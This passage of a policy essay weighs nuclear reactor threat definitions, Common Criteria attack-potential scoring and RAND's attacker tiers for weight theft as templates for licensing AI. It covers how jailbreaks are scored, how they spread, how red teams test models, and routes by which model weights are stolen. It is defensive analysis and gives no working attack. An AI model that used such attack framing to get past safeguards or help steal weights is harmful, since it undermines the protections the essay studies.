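A separate rule, section 50.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), exempts licence applicants from taking measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The commission adopted the rule amid fears that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. It wanted to make clear that private companies were not responsible for repelling attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

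In 2007 the commission declined to make operators defend against aircraft, but it wrote that it was not discounting the danger, so the exclusion does not show that such an attack is unlikely. Shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons, and other parts of the federal government were responsible for that. The commission pointed to air patrols by the armed forces, airport screening, and reinforced cockpit doors. In March 2006 it had rehearsed an aircraft attack with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI.

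Commenters objected that the phrase "enemy of the United States" was unclear and asked why it did not cover a group like al-Qaeda. The commission answered that the design basis threat depends on what attackers can do, not on who they are or who sponsors them. An attack can exceed that threat even if it does not come from an enemy state. This approach would suit AI even better, since a company that sees suspicious queries may never learn who sent them.

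Operators still have duties when an attack exceeds the design basis threat. The commission expects guards to keep fighting even as their effectiveness gradually declines, and requires plants to be able to keep the reactor and spent fuel cool after a large fire or explosion. Operators must therefore be able to limit the damage from an aircraft impact, though they don't have to stop the aircraft.

The commission refused to define exactly where the operator's responsibility ends and the government's begins, and preferred to have them plan together. It also acknowledged that it can't order troops to a plant or put federal guards there. The boundary therefore limits what the operator must provide, but it doesn't oblige the armed forces to provide the remaining protection, which depends on other agencies with their own powers and budgets.

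### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations wholesale, and to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks in reactor security. The commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would keep the design basis threat in section 73.1 as the standard for a plant's protection. But operators would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and would have to hold two tactical drills a year instead of four. The commission estimates that the rule would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all the savings going to the industry.

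Two of the changes directly affect how a defined attacker is used. One would let operators rely on police or other outside forces to meet the response requirements, although relying on them alone would need the commission's approval. The state would then help defend against attackers within the design basis threat as well as those beyond it.

The other change would exempt a plant from most of the main physical security rule if its operator shows that the design basis attacker could not cause a radiation release above set limits, even if no guard or worker intervened. This makes sense for a reactor with strong built-in protection, but it makes underestimating the attacker more dangerous. Guards at an ordinary plant might still stop attackers who were stronger than the commission assumed, but an exempt plant might have no armed guards.

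Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said in the commission's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists called the proposal a way to save reactor owners money and said it would make plants more vulnerable.

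### How far the comparison with AI holds

Attackers have to be physically present to storm a nuclear plant. In 2006 the United States had 103 commercial reactors at 65 sites (Wells, 2006, *Nuclear Power*), and the government can plan the defence of 65 known places. Attackers who fail will probably die or go to prison, so few groups try twice. Someone can attack a hosted AI model from anywhere, and may lose only an account if the attempt fails. One of the most important limits in a plant's design basis threat is the number of attackers who arrive together. A definition for AI must also set a maximum number of attempts and allow for many unconnected attackers trying at once.

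Those parallel attempts mean that a safeguard has to be more reliable. Suppose a regulator wants no more than a 5 per cent chance that anyone gets through. If a plant faces one assault in its lifetime, its guards need at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping it. If 1,000 teams attack a model, each with the same independent chance of success, that chance can be no higher than about one in 20,000. A regulator could define the same attacker in both cases and still need a far stronger safeguard for the model. An AI licence would therefore have to specify whether its assurance covers one attacker of the defined strength or everyone of that strength who is likely to try.

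Methods of attacking AI models also spread more easily than methods of attacking nuclear plants. A terrorist group that learns of a weak point in a plant's fence still needs recruits, weapons and transport, but a novice may be able to use a published jailbreak straight away. The attributes in section 73.1 describe what attackers bring with them, and a limit on skill makes sense there because military training takes time. For AI, the definition of the attacker must also cover what they can get from other people.

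An AI regulator would need to update the threat faster than the nuclear commission, which took nineteen months to issue its orders after September 2001, because a new jailbreak can reach thousands of people within a day. Confidential guidance that officials can revise without a new rule would help. The regulator could publish the kinds of attacker and keep the exact query budget secret. But secrecy would probably protect a model less well than a plant, because attackers can probe a hosted model and learn from its responses how much it can withstand.

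AI is in some respects easier to regulate than nuclear plants. A red team can carry out real attacks on an AI product every day, whereas a full-scale mock assault on a plant is a simulation that takes too many people and too much money to repeat daily. The nuclear commission also had to estimate the size of the attacking force mostly from attacks on other kinds of target. An AI company can study attempts against its own model, although its records won't include successful attacks it failed to notice.

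The rule on aircraft is a useful precedent for handling attackers beyond the design basis threat. An AI company that can't be sure of stopping a foreign intelligence service could still be required to look for signs of one, suspend the accounts involved, keep the records and alert the government. These steps would limit further harm, but the company couldn't take back a dangerous answer its model had already given.

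The government's side of the bargain is harder to reproduce for AI. Nuclear operators can leave defence against aircraft to the armed forces and aviation authorities because those bodies already have the necessary powers and have rehearsed with the commission. The emergency powers in the AI bills would let officials stop or restrict a model, which is different from defending one that stays in service. An agency could defend such a model by warning companies about foreign attackers, pursuing people who sell jailbreaks and, as some have proposed, helping to secure the weights. Unless a licence names an agency that has accepted this duty and can perform it, excluding stronger attackers from the threat a company must withstand would reduce the company's liability without protecting the public from those attackers.

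## Attack scoring for certified smart cards

The chips in passports, bank cards and security keys hold secrets that thieves want to copy. Many manufacturers seek certificates for these chips under Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. A laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body decides whether it passes. Common Criteria limits the attacker by effort, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists what the attacker can bring. Evaluators give each attack points for the effort it takes, and a product passes if every successful attack they find scores at least a set number of points.

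The European Union built its first cybersecurity certification scheme, the EUCC, on this standard (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026), so other EU rules can refer to its levels. For the hardware that protects keys in digital identity wallets, the European Commission expects a vulnerability analysis comparable to AVA_VAN.5, the highest of five levels. Technical documents set out the points behind that level, so a law can require resistance to a strong attacker without itself setting limits on skill or money.

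### How evaluators score an attack

Common Criteria (2022) scores attacks on five factors in its current general method. *Elapsed time* is the total time needed to find a weakness, develop an attack and carry it out. *Expertise* runs from laymen to experts in several fields. *Knowledge of the product* runs from public information to closely guarded design secrets. *Window of opportunity* covers the access the attacker needs and the risk of being noticed. *Equipment* runs from ordinary computers to specially made tools. The sum of the five scores is the *attack potential*.

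Adding the factors together allows for attackers who trade time, money and people for one another. The evaluator looks for the lowest-scoring combination that works.

Smart-card evaluators score attacks with their own set of points. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, divides an attack into *identification* (developing and demonstrating it) and *exploitation* (repeating it on another card). Evaluators add the points for both. ENISA has listed version 2 as the applicable version since December 2025.

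| Factor | General method | Smart-card method (identification + exploitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three 10; four 13; five 15; six 17; longer 19 | Under an hour 0 + 0; a day 1 + 3; a week 2 + 4; a month 3 + 6; over a month 5 + 8; over four months 6 + 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 | Layman 0 + 0; proficient 2 + 2; expert 5 + 4; multiple experts 7 + 6 |
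| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 | Public 0 + 0; restricted 2 + 2; sensitive 4 + 3; critical 6 + 5; "critical+" 9, with exploitation not practical |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 | Under 10 samples 0 + 0; under 30 1 + 2; under 100 2 + 4; over 100 3 + 6 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 | None 0 + 0; standard 1 + 2; specialised 3 + 4; bespoke 5 + 6; multiple bespoke 7 + 8 |
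| Special test samples | Not scored | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

A product fails a level if any successful attack scores below the minimum for that level. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, gives the same smart-card bands as ENISA.

| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Minimum score, general | Minimum score, smart cards |
|---|---|---|---|
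| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | Basic | 10 | 16 |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-basic | 14 | 21 |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | 25 |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | 31 |

The levels also differ in how thoroughly evaluators must search. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they must know attacks that appear only in conference papers and university theses, which the two lowest levels don't require. At the top two levels, they must also plan the search methodically. In law, an AVA_VAN level is the degree of evaluation activity carried out to determine a product's resistance (European Commission, 2025). An AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore means that evaluators searched hard for an attack below 31 points and found none, but it doesn't guarantee that none exists.

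If evaluators find an attack that scores above the limit, they report it as a *residual vulnerability* and the product can still pass. A chip certified at AVA_VAN.4 may therefore have a known weakness that a stronger attacker could exploit. An AI regulator could use the same category for jailbreaks that work but take more effort than the licence requires safeguards to withstand.

The points are conventions, which Common Criteria describes as "not mathematically proven" and says may need adjusting for different technologies. A smart card's developer can challenge the laboratory's score before certification, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree. The five factors leave out motivation because it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from it. An attack's score therefore doesn't give the probability of harm, which the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would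 need.

Evaluators have less time than the attackers they represent. ENISA expects about three person-months of testing for a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, and evaluators estimate how long the full attack would take. They may extrapolate from partial results only if measurements support it. They can also save time by using *open samples*, special versions of the product that let them run test software or switch off some defences. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed giving AI red teams similar advantages. The smart-card method also accounts for the advantage in the attack's score. Evaluators score the attack once with the sample, adding points for how hard an outsider would find it to get one, and once as if they had no sample. They normally keep the lower total.

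### A jailbreak on the same scale

Suppose an expert spends 40 hours in one week developing a universal jailbreak for a hosted AI model, using a public account and an ordinary computer. Somebody then publishes the method, and a layman can repeat it in an afternoon. The general table suits this case better because the smart-card version is written for physical products.

| Factor | Before publication | After publication |
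|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Attack potential** | **7** | **0** |

The model would fail even the lowest level before publication, since that level requires 10 points. To pass, it would have to resist this expert for more than two weeks. It would have to resist for more than two months to pass AVA_VAN.3, more than four months for AVA_VAN.4, and more than six months for AVA_VAN.5. The seven-hour attack that the AI Security Institute reported would score 6.

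These thresholds assume unlimited access, which a company can restrict. If it banned accounts so quickly that the expert needed at least 100 of them, an evaluator could treat each lost account like a card destroyed during testing. Access would then count as "difficult" and add 10 points, bringing the total to 17, enough for AVA_VAN.3. But once somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on the first attempt, a new attacker needs only one account and the score drops to zero.

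On the smart-card table, the same jailbreak would score 8 for identification and, if a layman could repeat it within an hour, 2 for exploitation. The method already assumes the worst case for sharing, in which the person who develops the attack writes a full script for somebody else to use. Once the certification body considers a new type of attack established, evaluators also stop awarding points for the time and expertise needed to develop it, which would reduce the jailbreak's total from 10 to 3.

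Separate scores are useful because they show how much of the protection depends on nobody sharing the method. In this example, 8 of the 10 points come from the first attacker's work, which a regulator who saw only the total could easily miss. An AI version would need its own point values, and Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks might help set them.

### ROCA

A certificate can fail because real attackers make more effort than the attacker definition specifies, or because the evaluators missed an attack that the definition covers. In the first case, the regulator should require resistance to a stronger attacker. That change won't help in the second case unless somebody also improves the search for attacks.

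In January 2017, researchers found a flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) traced it to how the chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. An RSA key is secure only if nobody can work out the two large prime numbers behind it, and Infineon's software chose primes with a structure that made them easier to find. An attacker needed only the public key, which its owner may share with anyone, and never had to touch the chip.

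The researchers estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would take a single processor about 141 years, but an attacker could spread the work over many rented machines for $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost $40 to $80. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought there might be 100 to 1,000 times as many. The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012.

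The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February and disclosed it publicly on 16 October. The cost of an attack then fell quickly. CERT-EU (2017), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, described an improved attack that was in some cases more than ten times as efficient. Early in November, Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported that graphics cards might reduce the average cost for a 2,048-bit key to $2,000. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), Estonia suspended about 760,000 identity cards, although its officials had no evidence of identity theft.

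The limit on the attacker's effort does not seem to have been too low. Even on assumptions that favour the chip, the attack scores 28 points on today's smart-card table, below the 31 needed for AVA_VAN.5. Developing it scores 16, for more than four months' work by experts in several fields with specialised equipment. Repeating it scores 12, for up to a month's work by a proficient person with specialised equipment. The security company RSA, in *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), noted that the chip was certified at EAL5+, a demanding package of evaluation requirements, although anyone could carry out the attack with few resources.

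But the rules may also have discouraged evaluators from looking. Under the current general method, vulnerability analysis doesn't cover direct attacks that rely on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm. Evaluators check separately whether the product implements the algorithm correctly. RSA encryption was sound, and the flaw was in how Infineon chose primes, so an evaluator could have classed it as either a weakness in the algorithm or an implementation error. If a similar rule applied when laboratories tested these chips, they may have left the problem to somebody else. Tests of the chip's random number generator wouldn't have revealed the flaw either, because it didn't depend on a faulty generator.

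ROCA was therefore mainly a missed attack, possibly because of a gap in scope. An AI licence could have a similar gap if its attacker definition allowed many queries but covered only attacks through the chat window. A red team could follow that definition and never test the fine-tuning service.

Ansper (2017), in slides presented in Estonia that November, asked how a product with such a flaw could pass certification, and answered that certification does not guarantee security against all known and unknown threats. That is correct, but it is little help to a government that relied on the certificate to choose a chip for its identity cards.

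### EUCLEAK

On 3 September 2024, the makers of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts, acknowledged another flaw in Infineon's software. Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab had found that one step in calculating a digital signature took a varying amount of time, which revealed something about the secret key. He could recover the key and clone the device by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes. Attacks that use physical traces of a calculation are called *side-channel attacks*.

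NinjaLab found that evaluators had missed the flaw in about 80 evaluations at the highest levels between 2010 and 2024. A reader's comment under Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes the details from Roche's paper. The evaluations were at AVA_VAN.4 for the security modules used in computers and at AVA_VAN.5 for the other products. Certifiers had also carried out just under 30 *certificate maintenances*, which extend an existing certificate to a slightly changed product.

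The flaw affected every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than 5.7, and NinjaLab believed it affected every Infineon security chip running the company's cryptographic library. Some products with such a chip were still not vulnerable, including Germany's online identity card, according to heise online. An attacker needed the device itself, technical skill and equipment costing about €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives the flaw a severity score of 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk.

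EUCLEAK is the clearer case of a missed attack. ENISA's list of methods that evaluators must consider includes side-channel attacks based on timing and electromagnetic emissions. Laboratories also had a close precedent. Roche recalls in *EUCLEAK* that in 2021 NinjaLab used a side-channel attack to clone Google's Titan security key, which contained a certified chip from another manufacturer.

The attack was also within the effort limit for AVA_VAN.5. Roche studied the software on an older card that had a similar chip and let him run his own programs. ENISA calls such a card a "sibling product" and would give 2 points for finding one. If developing the attack also took experts in several fields more than four months with specialised equipment, the score would be 18 points, including those 2. Repeating the attack would add 11 if an expert needed up to a day with similar equipment. The total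 of 29 is below the threshold of 31, even though these assumptions probably overstate the effort.

The verdict is less certain at AVA_VAN.4, which requires only 25 points. On the same assumptions, EUCLEAK would count as a residual vulnerability and the product would pass. But if developing the attack took one expert less than a month, and a proficient person could repeat it in a day, the total would be 22 and the product would fail. Whether anyone made a mistake could therefore depend on how the certification body judged expertise and time.

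It is harder to explain how so many evaluators missed the same flaw. If each of 80 evaluations had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be under 2 per cent. The evaluations probably weren't independent, because Common Criteria lets evaluators reuse up-to-date findings about a certified chip when somebody builds it into a new product. ENISA tells them not to use open samples to repeat the earlier evaluation. Reuse saves money, but an oversight in the first evaluation can pass into many later ones.

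For the same reason, an AI regulator should be careful about counting evaluations. Ten red teams that use the same list of known jailbreaks provide less evidence than ten teams that develop their own.

### What happens to the certificate

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EUCC scheme, has separate articles on the validity, review and withdrawal of certificates. A certificate can normally last no more than five years, though a national authority may approve a longer period. An AI licence could also have an expiry date, which would guarantee an eventual reassessment. But ROCA became much cheaper to exploit within weeks of its disclosure, so an expiry date can't be the only safeguard against new attacks.

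The European Commission therefore clarified in December 2025 that a change in the threat to a certified product can require a reassessment, even if the product hasn't changed. If the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If it fails, the body withdraws the certificate and may issue another with a different scope.

Reassessment is necessary because the same attack can lose points over time. ENISA expects to revise its tables as computers become faster and tools become cheaper and easier to get. Suppose evaluators find an attack that scores 33 and certify a chip at AVA_VAN.5. A few years later the technique is well established, so evaluators no longer award points for developing it and the score drops to 26. The chip would now fail, although the original evaluators made no mistake and the effort limit is still 31.

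Repairs can also create a problem for certification. The European Commission (2025) treats any change that may reduce the assurance expressed in a certificate as major, and major changes should require re-evaluation. According to SC Media, Infineon confirmed on 26 July 2024 that it had written and tested a patch for EUCLEAK. When NinjaLab published its findings in September, the patch had not, to NinjaLab's knowledge, passed a Common Criteria evaluation. Customers could therefore have either a certified library with a known flaw or a repaired library without a certificate. AI companies may need to change their safeguards several times a month, so a licence that required a full evaluation after each repair would leave known jailbreaks working for longer.

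Withdrawing a certificate doesn't repair products that people already own. Estonia could suspend its identity cards because the state ran the system that accepted them, but owners of older YubiKeys had no such fix. Similarly, a developer can suspend a hosted AI model but not the copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Publishing an attack also helps others repeat it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group set out to reproduce EUCLEAK at a client's request within months of its disclosure.

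NinjaLab nevertheless advised people to keep using the affected keys, because they still protected against phishing, in which a criminal tricks someone into logging in to a fake website. EUCLEAK requires physical access to the key, which a phisher doesn't have. A certification body could make the same distinction by withdrawing the claim that the product resists skilled attackers with physical access and certifying it for a narrower use.

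## RAND's attacker tiers for the theft of model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes five strengths of attacker and matches each with a level of protection for AI developers. A smart-card certificate is instead based on the effort an attack takes. RAND publishes its attackers' head counts and budgets, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps those figures secret for the attacker it specifies. After a theft, anyone can therefore ask whether the thieves were stronger than the attacker the developer had promised to withstand.

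The report covers only the theft, copying or imitation of model weights. It leaves out misuse through a model's ordinary interface, so a developer could score well on this scale and still offer a model that is easy to jailbreak.

### The five operational capacities

RAND calls its attacker tiers *operational capacities* and numbers them OC1 to OC5. This table follows the definitions in the RAND report and shows the rough upper limit on the strength of operations in each tier.

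| Tier | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access |
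| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

These limits describe a single operation rather than the whole organisation behind it. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserve OC5 for a handful of targets. A licence that named "foreign intelligence services" as the attacker would not specify whether the developer had to withstand a routine OC4 operation or a top-priority OC5 one, which has ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money.

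The budgets also leave out what attackers already own. RAND gives the example of a browser exploit that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it repeatedly, so its next attack costs much less. A state agency with $10 million to spend is therefore stronger than a criminal group with the same sum, and a licence that defined the attacker only by budget would not distinguish between them.

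RAND ranks attackers on a single scale, on which each tier includes the capacities of the tiers below. Insiders fit that scale badly because a senior researcher who copies the weights has much less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate, but already has the access that the syndicate lacks. RAND puts both in OC3 because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A company could stop every syndicate and still lose its weights to an employee, so a regulator that adopted OC3 would need to test defences against both.

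### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and combined their views with published evidence. It listed 38 attack routes in nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, reaching protected data or networks, physical intrusion, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring people. RAND included a route if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public.

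The experts estimated each tier's chance of success on each route, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). By these estimates, an OC1 attacker has a better than 20 per cent chance on 10 of the 38 routes, OC2 on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all of them. The largest jump, between OC2 and OC3, adds 14 routes, including bribery, extortion and direct physical access to sensitive systems.

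According to RAND's text, eight routes are likely to be feasible only for OC4 or OC5, though nine rows of its table fit that description. One such route is getting an agent hired by the company.

For example, RAND gives an OC1 amateur at most a 20 per cent chance of finding and using a *zero-day*, a software flaw that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed. The chance is 20 to 40 per cent for the lone professional in OC2, 60 to 80 per cent for the ten professionals in OC3, and above 80 per cent for both OC4 and OC5. OC4 and OC5 differ from OC3 mainly in being more likely to have a ready stock of zero-days. RAND gives OC3 a 20 to 40 per cent chance of having and using such a stock, OC4 a 60 to 80 per cent chance, and OC5 a chance of more than 80 per cent.

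Each of these figures describes a single operation. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, and counts an operation as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A complete theft may take several such steps, so the figures are not the chances of stealing the weights. However, the chance that somebody succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

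RAND used the scores to decide at which security level defences against each attack route should begin. It chose the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that route, then adjusted the result with the experts. Measures against zero-days therefore start at the second level, and measures against planted employees start at the fourth.

RAND describes each score as a rough centre of expert opinion, not a calculated average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The weaker agreement on OC4 and OC5 is unsurprising, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

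### What a security level claims

Each of RAND's five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attacker tier of the same number. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | What RAND claims for it | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely stop amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Can likely stop most OC2 efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
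| SL3 | Can likely stop crime syndicates or insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Can likely stop most OC4 operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

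The claim gets weaker at the higher levels, and RAND does not quantify "likely" at any level. Suppose an SL4 developer has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each OC4 operation, and foreign agencies try ten times over several years. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. RAND's claim would still be true, because the developer would probably stop most of the operations, but a single success is enough to lose the weights.

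RAND compiled the measures for each level from existing guidance, research and rounds of consultation. It did not test them by building systems to each specification and attacking them, and it says the result is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it consulted largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but an SL4 or SL5 rating is a disputed professional judgment. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

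A regulator could directly test defenses against the lower levels of attacker. An OC3 attack takes ten professionals, several months and $1 million, which a large AI company can afford. An OC4 operation takes $10 million, a thousandth of the development spending that would make the FRONTIER Act's verification rules apply to a company. But a private red team can't buy a state's legal cover or its power to intercept communications, so it could be weaker than an OC4 attacker with the same budget.

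*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, calls for quarterly "live-fire" exercises in which the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems. The teams would use zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. The exercises would resemble the mock assaults on nuclear plants. But even these agencies are unlikely to spend $1 billion on a test, so any finding about OC5 would require extrapolating from a smaller attack.

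A regulator can't infer much from the absence of known thefts because, according to RAND, most of the advanced groups that break into networks and stay there go undiscovered for years. A later RAND report on enforcing AI security standards, which draws on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, treats verification as one of the foundations of such a regime, separate from the requirements.

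### The level companies aim for

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm from both stolen and deployed models as misuse. In his proposal, Nevo criticised an earlier version of the framework for planning only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. He added that OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

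Google DeepMind updated its policy in April 2026. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company's target against misuse is now "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors. Those attackers belong to OC3, so the new level covers part of the gap between SL2 and SL3. But RAND defines no such level, so a regulator would have to ask which OC3 attackers the added measures are supposed to stop.

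The case for stopping short of SL3 depends on whether people interested in biological or chemical weapons have the skills and money of an OC3 group. If they rarely do, they may be dangerous as users but pose little threat of theft. But RAND's examples of OC3 attackers include well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. The thief also needn't be the person who misuses the model, since a crime syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to someone who could never have broken in.

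A target level also does not show what protection a company has achieved. The clearest public judgments of actual protection are negative ones about SL5. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving it was "currently not possible", and Nevo later wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI while defending it against the top operations of the most capable states. To get a licence, a company would have to show which measures it has in place and what happened when somebody attacked them.

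### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from the laboratories. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft adopts RAND's OC5 attacker and concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The group hopes that laboratories that prepare these early could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

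The draft keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", closed systems inside a network with no outside connections. Only approved, signed code can run in an enclave, each enclave must stay within one building, and there is a physical limit on how much data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, an attacker who had taken over the enclave's software would still need about 23 days to send out a full copy, which gives the company time to notice.

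Larger transfers would have to be carried on encrypted drives, which could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Some experts in the 2024 study considered limits of this kind extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive.

Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting. Only people with the highest grade could enter the secure areas without an escort, and even they could not be there alone. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government help.

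Other requirements depend on technology that does not exist yet. Companies would have to screen all outside data for hidden attacks, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. Current AI chips do not meet the requirements either, and their makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A regulator could use the draft to tell companies what to start building, but could not yet find any company compliant.

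A network without outside connections also can't serve customers over the internet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models, with hardware links that carry data in only one direction. It acknowledges constraints including limited connectivity and fixed software. Fixed software might be a problem for misuse safeguards, which a company may need to change within days of learning about a new jailbreak. A regulator that demanded the strongest protection against theft could therefore make protection against misuse harder to maintain.

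### Where the state comes in

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919), which Representative LaHood introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, would direct the National Security Agency to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft. The agency would have to identify any security levels that require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing AI systems. It would also have to describe how the government could build such systems in a highly secure environment of its own.

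The playbook would help a regulator divide responsibility between companies and the state. But the bill states that its clause on security levels authorises no regulatory or enforcement action, and it does not oblige any agency to defend a company. The bill defines the attackers as states and "other highly resourced actors capable of technology theft". This definition is circular, because any well-resourced actor that stole a model would fit it. RAND's tiers could supply the missing limits, and the bill directs the agency to work with a federally funded research centre that has studied how to protect AI models from states.

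The division matters because RAND's list of attack routes includes a military takeover of the site, on which even OC5 scores only 20 to 40 per cent. American nuclear operators don't have to defend against an attack by a foreign military, but an AI licence that simply required protection against OC5 would appear to give a company that duty. If the licence instead excluded all state attackers, it would also exclude the routine hacking that makes up most OC4 operations.

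### Stealing ideas instead of weights

An attacker can also steal the knowledge needed to build a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to this kind of theft. It lists 44 routes, including six specific to knowledge, such as drawing information out of employees in conversation or looking at someone's screen. Its five "insight security levels" use the same attacker tiers as the levels for weights.

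A thief who builds their own model needs no jailbreak, because the model has only the safeguards they choose to give it. But they still need computing power, data and skilled engineers. Stolen weights are dangerous in the hands of a wider range of attackers because they work immediately.

This kind of theft also depends less on the attacker's resources. The experts judged several routes feasible even for OC1, including exposed passwords and leaks from former employees, because these routes rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A licence that required "level 3 security" would therefore have to specify what the company must protect at that level.

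### Attackers who use AI

RAND's limits on people, time and money are useful only if they indicate what an attacker can do, and AI tools change what an attacker can do with the same resources. Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers with few resources. AI helps defenders too, but he warns that they may adopt it more slowly, because they often have to evaluate new tools, get approval and coordinate before using them on critical systems.

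If an AI tool let one professional search for zero-days as well as ten can without it, OC2's score for zero-days would rise from 2 to 4, even though the attacker still had one person and $10,000. If a tool made an amateur as effective as a professional was in 2024, OC1's score would rise from 1 to 2. Under RAND's rule for assigning measures, defences against zero-days would then move from SL2 down to SL1. A company that had met SL1 would no longer be likely to stop amateurs, even though neither its systems nor the published limits on the amateur had changed.

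RAND expected some of its scores to become outdated. It marked seven attack routes that could change very rapidly, namely social engineering, password guessing and the five routes specific to AI. It did not mark the search for zero-days this way.

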